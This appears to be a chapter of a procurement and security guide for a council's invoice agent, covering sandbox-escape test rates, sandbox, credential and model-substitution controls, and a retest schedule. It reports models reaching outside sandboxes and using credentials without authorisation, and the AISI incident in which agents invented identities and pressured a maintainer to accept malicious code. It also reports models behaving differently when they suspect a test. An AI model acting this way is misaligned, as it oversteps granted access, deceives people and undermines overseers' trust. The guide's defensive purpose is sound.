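Anthropic counts three things separately: reaching or trying to reach outside the sandbox, using what is there, and using it without reasonable authorisation. The first and last columns in the table of published figures come from 杨, and *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* (Faisal, 2026) gives the same figures for the newest models. The middle column comes from coverage of the Mythos 5.2 launch two weeks earlier, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026). It probably reflects the same test, but the set of scenarios may have differed.

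| Model | Reached or tried to reach outside | Used outside credentials or files | Used them without reasonable authorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | – | 39% | 25.8% |
| Mythos 5.1 | – | – | 12.7% |
| Opus 5.5 | 21–32% | 3.3% | 0.6–1.6% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 21–32% | 3.1% | 0.6–1.6% |

The ranges cover Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models together. Anthropic ran all the models without the safeguards that its products include.

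Every sandbox in the test had a way out, so the 3.1% figure measures how the model behaves when nothing reliable stops it. It does not mean that a sandbox holds 97% of the time. The council's rules treat this behavior as a kind of refusal, which does not count as inability.

The rate of unauthorised use fell from 12.7% to 1.6% or less between versions 5.1 and 5.2, even though the models became more capable. METR (2026), an independent group that evaluates AI systems, judged Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with verifiable results. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model with different safeguards, so this comparison reflects a gain in ability between versions. Anthropic has not fully established why the rate fell, but its researchers think that training on examples of respecting boundaries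 may have helped. The newer models still tried to reach the outside in at least a fifth of scenarios, so they had not become worse at noticing a way out.

Instructions worked better here than in the study by Yang and colleagues. When the system prompt described the sandbox, stated what was off limits, and told the model to stop and report if it lacked permission, attempts to reach outside the sandbox fell by 68% to 96%. For the newest models, the rate fell to about 2% or lower. Anthropic's models are much larger than the three Qwen3 models, and the instruction was also more specific, such as "you may not use the network" rather than "prefer the tool with the fewest permissions", which leaves the agent to decide which tool that is.

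Anthropic also gave the models a tool for reporting flaws in the sandbox and used auto mode, which checks an agent's actions before they run. With all three measures, unauthorised use fell to zero for five models and to 0.1% for Mythos 5. If each model attempted 1,700 independent scenarios, finding zero cases would rule out a rate above about 0.2%. But the scenarios share 26 sandboxes, so the actual upper limit is higher, and a real sandbox may have a flaw that none of them has. Anthropic warns that the results are not probabilities for real use and that none of these measures replaces configuring and patching the sandbox properly.

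### The UK AI Security Institute's incident

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for testing how well AI agents can attack computer systems. An agent had to find a protected piece of data on the network. AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in ten of those runs took 19 actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

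Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs. The other two came from one of the 35 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The actions can't be treated as independent events, because one agent left public messages that agents in later runs found and used.

No agent escaped from its sandbox. AISI had deliberately given the agents access to the open internet so they could download tools and work under the same conditions as a skilled human attacker. It had also switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, to measure the most the models could do. Nobody had told the agents not to use the connection for anything else or not to deceive people. AISI says such instructions had not seemed necessary for models with alignment training.

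The intended limit therefore existed only as an expectation among the staff. If someone had written it as an inability requirement, its main parts might have been:

- Effect: the agent cannot send a message, file or piece of code to anyone outside the test, or use an account on a public service.
- Parties: the model itself, including when it cannot solve the task.
- Mechanism: an access limit. The test machines can reach only the simulated network and a store of approved tools. Refusal by the model does not count.
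- Evidence: before the first run, a script on a test machine tries to contact an outside server that AISI controls.

Anyone who wrote down this requirement would have noticed that open internet access contradicts it. The script would also have exposed the problem on its first attempt, without involving a model. The requirement would still have let the agents get the tools they needed. AISI already used detailed network controls in all its other evaluations and is now adding them to its cyber ranges, where staff will have to justify internet access each time.

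The task had faults too. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to treat the challenge as impossible to solve within its intended scope. AISI suspects that nearly impossible tasks push models towards more extreme methods. That can't be the whole explanation, because some agents behaved the same way when they had everything they needed to solve the challenge as intended.

The main reason not to blame the specification alone is that a human tester given the same vague brief would have known not to deceive a stranger. Anthropic reviewed the runs in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Arghire's *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (2026) reports that the company called the behaviour severe and found serious overreach and dishonesty. AISI says it can't yet tell when the agent recognised that its actions were real, or how far it treated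 them as part of a fictional exercise.

Both criticisms can be right, since the model behaved badly and AISI had left it free to do so. A buyer can't change how a model is inclined to behave but has a good deal of control over what it is free to do.

AISI was not monitoring the agents' actions as they happened, so the behaviour, which began on 25 July, went unnoticed until the morning of 28 July. General security monitoring then detected unusual data leaving a test machine, and staff stopped every run within an hour.

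### How restrictions fail

These incidents and several others fall into three groups, and each needs a different check. In the first, nobody had removed the access. In the second, the barrier had a flaw. In the third, an action the agent was allowed to take had an effect nobody had foreseen.

Anthropic's tests provide the clearest example of access that nobody had removed. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations, and the company later found a fourth case. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that in all four cases, the instructions told the model it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the open internet. The same outside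 partner had built all four evaluations.

The search for these cases shows how easily an organisation can lose track of what its agents can reach. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts from tests in which it believed a model could have had internet access. That scan missed other tests that had a connection, including one from January 2026 that the company found only in August. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. This wider search found no other cases as serious. A script that tried to contact an outside server from each test environment would have taken far less effort, and it would have found the connections before the incidents happened.

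A flawed barrier is harder to find in advance. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models got past a boundary it had assumed would contain them during a cyber test and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In a case Anthropic rated as low severity, an outside tester saw Mythos 5.1 use a flaw in a sandbox to read files outside it. In such cases, an export of roles and connections would look correct, and the barrier would still refuse ordinary forbidden requests from a test script. The buyer has to keep the software patched, limit how much of it the agent can access, and place a second, independent barrier behind the first.

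The agents in the AISI incident used access they had been permitted. They had internet access for downloading tools, and they used it to contact people. The Coalition for Secure AI gives a smaller example, in which an agent's authority specified the endpoint (the address where a service accepts requests) but not whose reservation the agent could change. The council had the same problem when its agent could edit a shared spreadsheet that fed the supplier database. Each of these grants works as written, so checking that it does would not reveal the problem. Someone has to trace the action's effects through the other systems, then narrow the grant to the records and recipients the task needs.

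### Whether capability defeats every restriction

One reading of these events is that access limits hold only temporarily. The argument is that all software has flaws and more capable models find more of them, so a capable enough model will get past any software barrier. Both premises are sound. Opus 5 found flaws in almost four fifths of the targets in one of Anthropic's tests. Schneier on Security's *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (2026) quotes a tester who concluded that an off-the-shelf virtual machine can't contain a modern agent with strong cyber skills.

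The opposing reading, that these were configuration faults, fits most of the cases better. In Anthropic's four incidents there was no network restriction to defeat, and AISI's agents used a connection that the institute had given them. A weaker model would have had the same access, so these incidents can't show that capable models can defeat restrictions.

The flawed barriers do support the first reading. But barriers differ in how exposed they are, so it doesn't follow that every restriction will fail. An agent that can run any program inside a virtual machine can probe a very large amount of complicated software for a mistake. The council's invoice agent can send only six kinds of request, and the values it supplies are mostly numbers and fixed codes. To release a payment, it would have to find a flaw in the gateway or the finance system using only those requests, obtain someone else's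 credential, or mislead the finance officer. The finance system fills in the payee and the account on the draft the officer sees, so the agent has little room to mislead the officer.

The dispute therefore depends more on how much software the agent can reach than on how capable the model is. The finance system may mishandle those six requests, but an engineer can test six narrow operations far more thoroughly than an entire operating system, and can keep reducing what the agent is allowed to send. The argument also applies less well to requirement E. A little training can restore a removed ability, so that restriction is usually defeated by someone who has the weights, even if the model is weak.

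Configuration faults are still a concern. Anthropic and AISI employ specialists in this work, and both left agents with access they should not have had. A council with a small IT department will make similar mistakes. Each mistake also becomes more serious as models become more capable. An earlier model might have left an open connection unused or failed at whatever it tried, while a stronger one can work on a problem for days and follow a route that nobody had thought of. AISI admits that it had judged the risk of open internet access acceptable for earlier models and was too slow to reconsider.

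Greater capability therefore weakens some restrictions and makes lapses in the others matter more. A direct test of the dispute would give models of increasing ability a reason to get past the same correctly configured barrier. Siren isn't such a test because its sandboxes are deliberately faulty. Until someone runs one, the council should base its confidence in requirement A on how little its agent can access and on having two separate checks, not on the absence of reported failures.

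### How far the test conditions carry over

AISI stresses that it saw only a few events, under unusual conditions, and can't say how likely they are elsewhere. Some of those conditions don't exist in an accounts office. A cyber challenge asks the agent to attack something, so the agent only has to pick the wrong target to cause harm, whereas an agent that matches invoices to orders isn't asked to attack anything. The models also ran without the filters that normally block cyber misuse. AISI says the configurations it tested are not on sale, although vetted organisations can apply to use Mythos, the version without Fable's stronger safeguards.

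The filters matter less to the council than they might seem to, because they screen for dangerous cyber activity. An agent may read a folder it should not see, or pay the wrong supplier, without any such activity.

Broad access is common outside tests. Anthropic writes in *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) that a year earlier it would have refused outright to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service. Such access is now routine there because it makes developers more productive. Anthropic observes that failures have become less likely, but the damage one failure could do keeps growing. Human approval only partly offsets this risk. Users of Anthropic's coding agent approved about 93% of the permission requests they saw, and paid less attention to each as the number of requests rose.

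Difficult tasks are common too. An invoice that refers to a cancelled order can't be matched. A finance system that times out at month-end produces the same kind of error that led agents to use more powerful tools in the study by Yang and colleagues. The council should include unmatched invoices and simulated outages when it tests the agent's behaviour.

A model may also behave differently in tests because it doubts that the situation is real, and this effect is harder to assess. If it treats its surroundings as fictional, it may act more recklessly than it would in a real office, in which case tests exaggerate the danger, but it may behave better than usual if it suspects a test. Pogorelec reports that Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicions of being tested more often than other recent Claude models, and that Anthropic considers its real-world behaviour harder to predict as a result. The 3.1% figure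 could therefore be too high or too low for ordinary use.

Even with an accurate rate, the council would need to estimate how often the opportunity arises. Suppose it processes 12,000 invoices a year, and for one invoice in a thousand, a useful file or credential is within the agent's reach outside its sandbox. At 3.1%, the agent would use one about once every three years. At Mythos 5's rate of 39%, it would do so almost five times a year. The council can't choose the model's rate, and the supplier may change the model, but the council can reduce the opportunities by keeping stray credentials and shared folders off the virtual machine.

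## Keeping the result valid after updates

The baseline behind a test result can change within weeks. Between 22 September and 9 November 2026, Anthropic released four new models for general use, set a closing date for an older one, and changed which web pages one of its tools could open (*Claude Platform release notes*, 2026). A council's own staff also add connections, lend roles and adjust settings. Any of these changes can enable the agent to do something it previously couldn't, without anyone noticing, because it still processes invoices as before.

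### What makes a result expire

| Change | Requirements it can break | How it would show |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier changes the model | E | The new model completes a task in Annex 4 |
| A tool gains a function | A, B, C or D, depending on the function | The live list of tools differs from the recorded one, or a forbidden request succeeds |
| A tool's description changes | None directly, but the model may misuse operations it already has | The text differs from the recorded copy |
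| Staff add a connection | A, B, C or D | The path search finds a new route |
| Roles accumulate | A, B, C or D | The export of roles differs, or a forbidden request succeeds |
| The agent's stored memory grows | C, and an assumption behind the tests for E | Details of one invoice are still in storage when the next one starts |

In principle, requirements A to D still hold with a new model, because the finance system refuses a release command from any model. But new models often need new supporting software. Anthropic lists five ways code written for Claude Sonnet 5 can break on Sonnet 5.5. For example, developers can no longer force the model to call a tool. A supplier who fixes such a fault in a hurry may also change the gateway's settings, so the council should repeat the access tests after a model change too.

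Even an update that tightens one limit can lead staff to loosen another. Anthropic hosts agents for customers, who can restrict an agent's sandbox to a list of permitted sites. Until 7 October 2026, that list did not cover the agent's tools for searching the web and fetching pages. A script inside the sandbox could have been blocked from every outside address while the fetching tool could still open them, unless the customer had restricted that tool separately. Anthropic then applied the list to both tools, and agents that relied on an unlisted site stopped receiving its pages. Staff who restored access by adding the site to the list would also have opened it to the sandbox, weakening requirement C.

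Roles accumulate when nobody reviews them after delivery. In the procurement scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, the organisation checked the agent's permissions only when it first deployed the agent. A permission can also keep working after it is removed. In another of the agencies' scenarios, a customer-support agent stores the authorisation decisions it received at start-up, and an attacker who compromises one component uses those decisions to reach functions that should need a fresh check each time. If the council's gateway stored decisions this way, removing a role from the agent would have no effect until the gateway restarted.

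Stored memory and tool descriptions both add text to the model's input, and Li and colleagues list both as ways an attacker can redirect an agent. ToolFence's rule that outside text cannot create a permission covers both, so a bad tool description could make the council's agent flag valid invoices but could not give it the release operation. Memory also causes a problem for requirement E, because the Annex 4 tasks only allow for a guide that fits into one invoice, and an agent that keeps notes could collect a longer guide over several. Clearing the memory after each invoice, which the council already wants for requirement C, prevents this.

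### Pinning the model version

Version pinning means naming one exact model version in every request. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, the weights and configuration behind a model ID never change, and an updated model gets a new ID. For some older models, the company also accepts aliases, shorter names that point to the latest version. In 2025, an alias typically moved within a week of a new release, according to Anthropic's *Models overview*. A buyer can't distinguish an alias from a fixed version by name alone, since "claude-sonnet-4-6" is a fixed version and "claude-sonnet-4-5" is an alias.

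Pinning the model does not freeze the software around it. Anthropic says that the request router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic (which picks each token from the model's probabilities) can change, with minor effects on behaviour. These changes matter little for requirement E, which concerns the model without filters, but a stricter classifier could start rejecting valid invoices.

A pinned version also lasts only until the company retires the model. On 30 September 2026, Anthropic announced that it would retire Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November, about 14 months after the date in that model's ID. Two months is enough time for one full ability test of a replacement, and barely enough to test a second if the first fails. A more basic problem is that a pin is only a promise by the company running the model to keep serving the same version, and users can't verify from the replies which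 weights produced them.

### Signed tool manifests

A tool manifest is a file that lists each tool's name, version, description and arguments. After approving the file, the council's engineer computes a hash of it, a short string that changes if anyone alters a single character. The engineer signs the hash with a key that neither the supplier nor the agent holds. The gateway compares every tool list it receives with the signed manifest and blocks any tool that differs. It should also show the model the stored descriptions instead of the ones it receives. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend similar checks for an agent's task definitions and constraints.

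The comparison is exact, but it covers only what a tool server declares. Suppose the maker of the finance system changes "draft payment" so that drafts under £100 go to the bank automatically. The name, description and arguments stay the same, so the manifest still matches, yet the agent can now release payments. Only a test that creates a small draft and then checks the bank account would reveal the change.

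### Hardware attestation

A trusted execution environment is a sealed area of a processor that the computer's operator cannot read or alter. When software loads there, the processor records the software's hash and signs it with a key built into the chip. The buyer checks the signature and compares the hash with the one for the tested version. If the hash covers the model's weights, it identifies the model more reliably than any test of its replies. The buyer has to trust the chip's manufacturer, rather than the operator, about what is running.

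In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured how much sealing slowed an 8-billion-weight Llama model on one Nvidia processor. With 64 requests at once, the sealed version produced 943 tokens a second instead of 971, a loss of under 3%. With a single request, the loss was about 15%, and the first token took 9% to 16% longer to arrive. Larger models that need many processors may slow down more.

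The main obstacle is that the operator has to offer attestation. Someone also has to publish the correct hashes, which requires open software and a way to verify the weights. A large developer may resist both, but a supplier running a small public model for invoices could provide them fairly easily.

Attestation covers only what runs inside the sealed area, so it doesn't cover the tools, roles and connections in the council's own systems. The operator could also show the buyer one attested machine and send the invoices to another, unless the agent's encrypted connection ends inside the attested software. A correct hash shows only that the software is the version the council tested, so any flaw the tests missed is still there.

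### Detecting a substituted model

Without attestation, the council has to infer the model's identity from its replies. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) show why a buyer might want to check it. They tested 24 endpoints from three resellers that offer well-known models without documenting their source, and 11 failed an identity check. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 84% of medical questions correctly through Google's own service, but about 37% through the resellers. These resellers get round regional restrictions, so their failure rate is a poor guide to that of ordinary suppliers. Zhang and colleagues also warn that passing one check does not establish that later replies come from the same model.

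Operators usually substitute a cheaper model, which tends to be worse at writing exploits. The greater danger for requirement E is that the supplier upgrades from the small tested model to a stronger one because it reads poor scans better. A cheaper substitute can also be a risk if it is quantised, meaning its weights are stored with less precision to save memory. This rounding might undo a capability removal that relied on small changes to the weights.

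Cai and colleagues found that early text-based tests were poor at detecting such small changes. Classifiers trained to distinguish a quantised model's text from the original's were right about half the time, the same as guessing. A statistical comparison of replies did better on large models, but if the operator sent only 20% of requests to the quantised version, the test raised an alarm no more often than it would by chance.

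Some services also return log probabilities, which show the probability the model assigned to each of the leading candidates for the next token. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the letter "x" every hour and compared the average values over time. In laboratory tests this could detect a single step of fine-tuning, at a cost of about $0.14 a year. Over more than four months, they saw 37 likely changes across 189 commercial endpoints, with none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints and two at Azure's four. When they asked four operators about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two declined to give details. The method can't distinguish a new model from new server software, and only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on a large marketplace returned log probabilities.

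A later method, described in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), needs only text. It looks for prompts on which two next tokens are almost tied, so that identical requests get different answers even at the lowest randomness setting. A slight change to the weights breaks the tie, and one answer becomes dominant. In 23 days of monitoring, 8 of 53 endpoints changed. One operator confirmed in its public log that it had redirected requests for a Mistral model to an entirely different one. The method doesn't work if the service hides the model's reasoning, because the tester can't see the first token. It may also fail on some of the newest models, such as Claude Haiku 5.5, which can reject requests that set the level of randomness and omits its reasoning text by default.

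Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, avoid the need for minimum randomness by asking the model to pick from a short list of letters, numbers or colours. Models have different favourites, so the pattern of choices works as a fingerprint. The tester collects 1,000 answers to each of five prompts from a trusted copy, then 50 answers to each from the endpoint under test. For each prompt, a standard test gives a value pⱼ, the probability of a difference at least this large if both models were the same. The method combines the five values as

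T = mean of tan(π(½ − pⱼ)), and p = ½ − arctan(T)/π

A small pⱼ becomes a very large number, so one revealing prompt can outweigh four uninformative ones. If one prompt gives a p-value of 0.0001 and the other four give 0.5, T is about 637 and the combined p-value is 0.0005.

Miao and colleagues tested this on 16 current models. For the four models they studied most closely, more than 99.5% of decisions were correct, at $0.003 to $0.048 a test. That average is a poor measure of the false alarm rate, because 15 of every 16 comparisons involved a real substitution. At the usual 5% threshold, a nightly test of an honest supplier would raise about 18 false alarms a year. Repeating the test after each alarm would reduce this to about one, if the two results are independent.

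Changing a setting, such as adding a neutral system prompt or shortening the permitted reply, also caused alarms for some models. The council can accept these alarms, because a changed setting is also a departure from the baseline. A dishonest operator could recognise the test prompts and send only those to the correct model. This problem is more serious, and Miao and colleagues do not solve it. The council can make such evasion harder by sending the prompts at irregular times over the agent's own connection. It should collect the reference answers from the copy that the outside team tested for requirement E, so that each nightly comparison is against the tested model.

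### A retest schedule for the invoice agent

The schedule below assumes that outside testers cost £800 a day and that each attempt at an Annex 4 task costs £1.

| When | Test | Size and effort |
|---|---|---|
| Every night, and after any change to the model, roles, tools or settings | Forbidden requests from a script | About 200 requests; minutes of computer time |
| Every night | Comparison of roles, connections and tools with the baseline | Minutes of computer time |
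| Every night | Test for a substituted model | 250 short requests; under $20 a year |
| At every new connection, and once a month | Path search | Minutes to run; up to a day of staff time for each new route |
| At every new model version | First attempt at the Annex 4 tasks, with no further training | 299 attempts; about £300 |
| At every version that passes the first attempt, and every six months | Full ability test | 20 working days and £10,000 of training; about £26,000 |

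The first figure comes from trying each of the 34 removed operations through three interfaces, both directly and through the gateway, for a total of 204 requests. The script that sends them should run on the live system, using the test supplier and the one-penny draft. An engineer might need a week to write it, and after that it needs attention only when something fails.

A nightly test can miss a right that an administrator grants at nine in the morning and removes at five, so the council should have the finance system start the test script whenever its log records a change to the agent's roles. The monthly path search is meant to find connections that nobody reported. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also recommend regularly comparing the register of approved agents with the agents that are running, which would reveal an assistant that an employee built without approval.

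Requirement E is by far the most expensive to maintain. One success in the first attempt is enough to reject a new version, so rejecting most upgrades to a strong general-purpose model would cost £300 or less. But a model that passes needs the full test twice a year, at about £52,000, which is more than the £40,000 order for the agent. A supplier could share that cost among all the customers who use the same model. If the supplier won't, the council would do better to drop E and make sure the agent has no means of running code.

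### When a test fails

If a forbidden request succeeds, the script should suspend the agent's account immediately, without waiting for staff. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend automatic restrictions of this kind. The script's account should be able to suspend the agent but not to grant any rights. The script must suspend the agent both in the finance system and at the bank, and cancel its open sessions, unexpired tokens and stored authorisation decisions. If the permitted request at the start of the script fails, the test is inconclusive, and a person should review it before the agent loses access.

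The council should save the evidence before anyone repairs the system, because reinstalling the virtual machine could erase it. The evidence includes the finance system, gateway and firewall logs, the current roles and tool list, and the agent's memory. The council should copy it to a store that neither the agent nor the supplier can change. The agencies also advise holding any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it.

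The council then tells the supplier and the finance officer. It also tells the bank if A or B failed, and its own data protection officer if C failed. Staff check every payment, supplier change and outgoing message since the last successful test. That means about 50 invoices for a working day if tests run nightly, or 12,000 if the last test was a year ago.

Returning to the last approved version may close the route quickly, but it does not undo a change to a bank account number or recover data that has left the council. The engineer should run the whole script and the path search again after the repair, since it may have opened another route. The council should restore the account only after these checks.

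If the model fails requirement E, the council keeps the previous version in service if it is still available, and otherwise suspends the agent until another model passes. It cannot fix this failure by withdrawing a permission, because E concerns what the model knows. If the test for a substituted model raises an alarm twice, the council should treat E as unmet until the supplier has explained the change and the outside team has tested the model now running.
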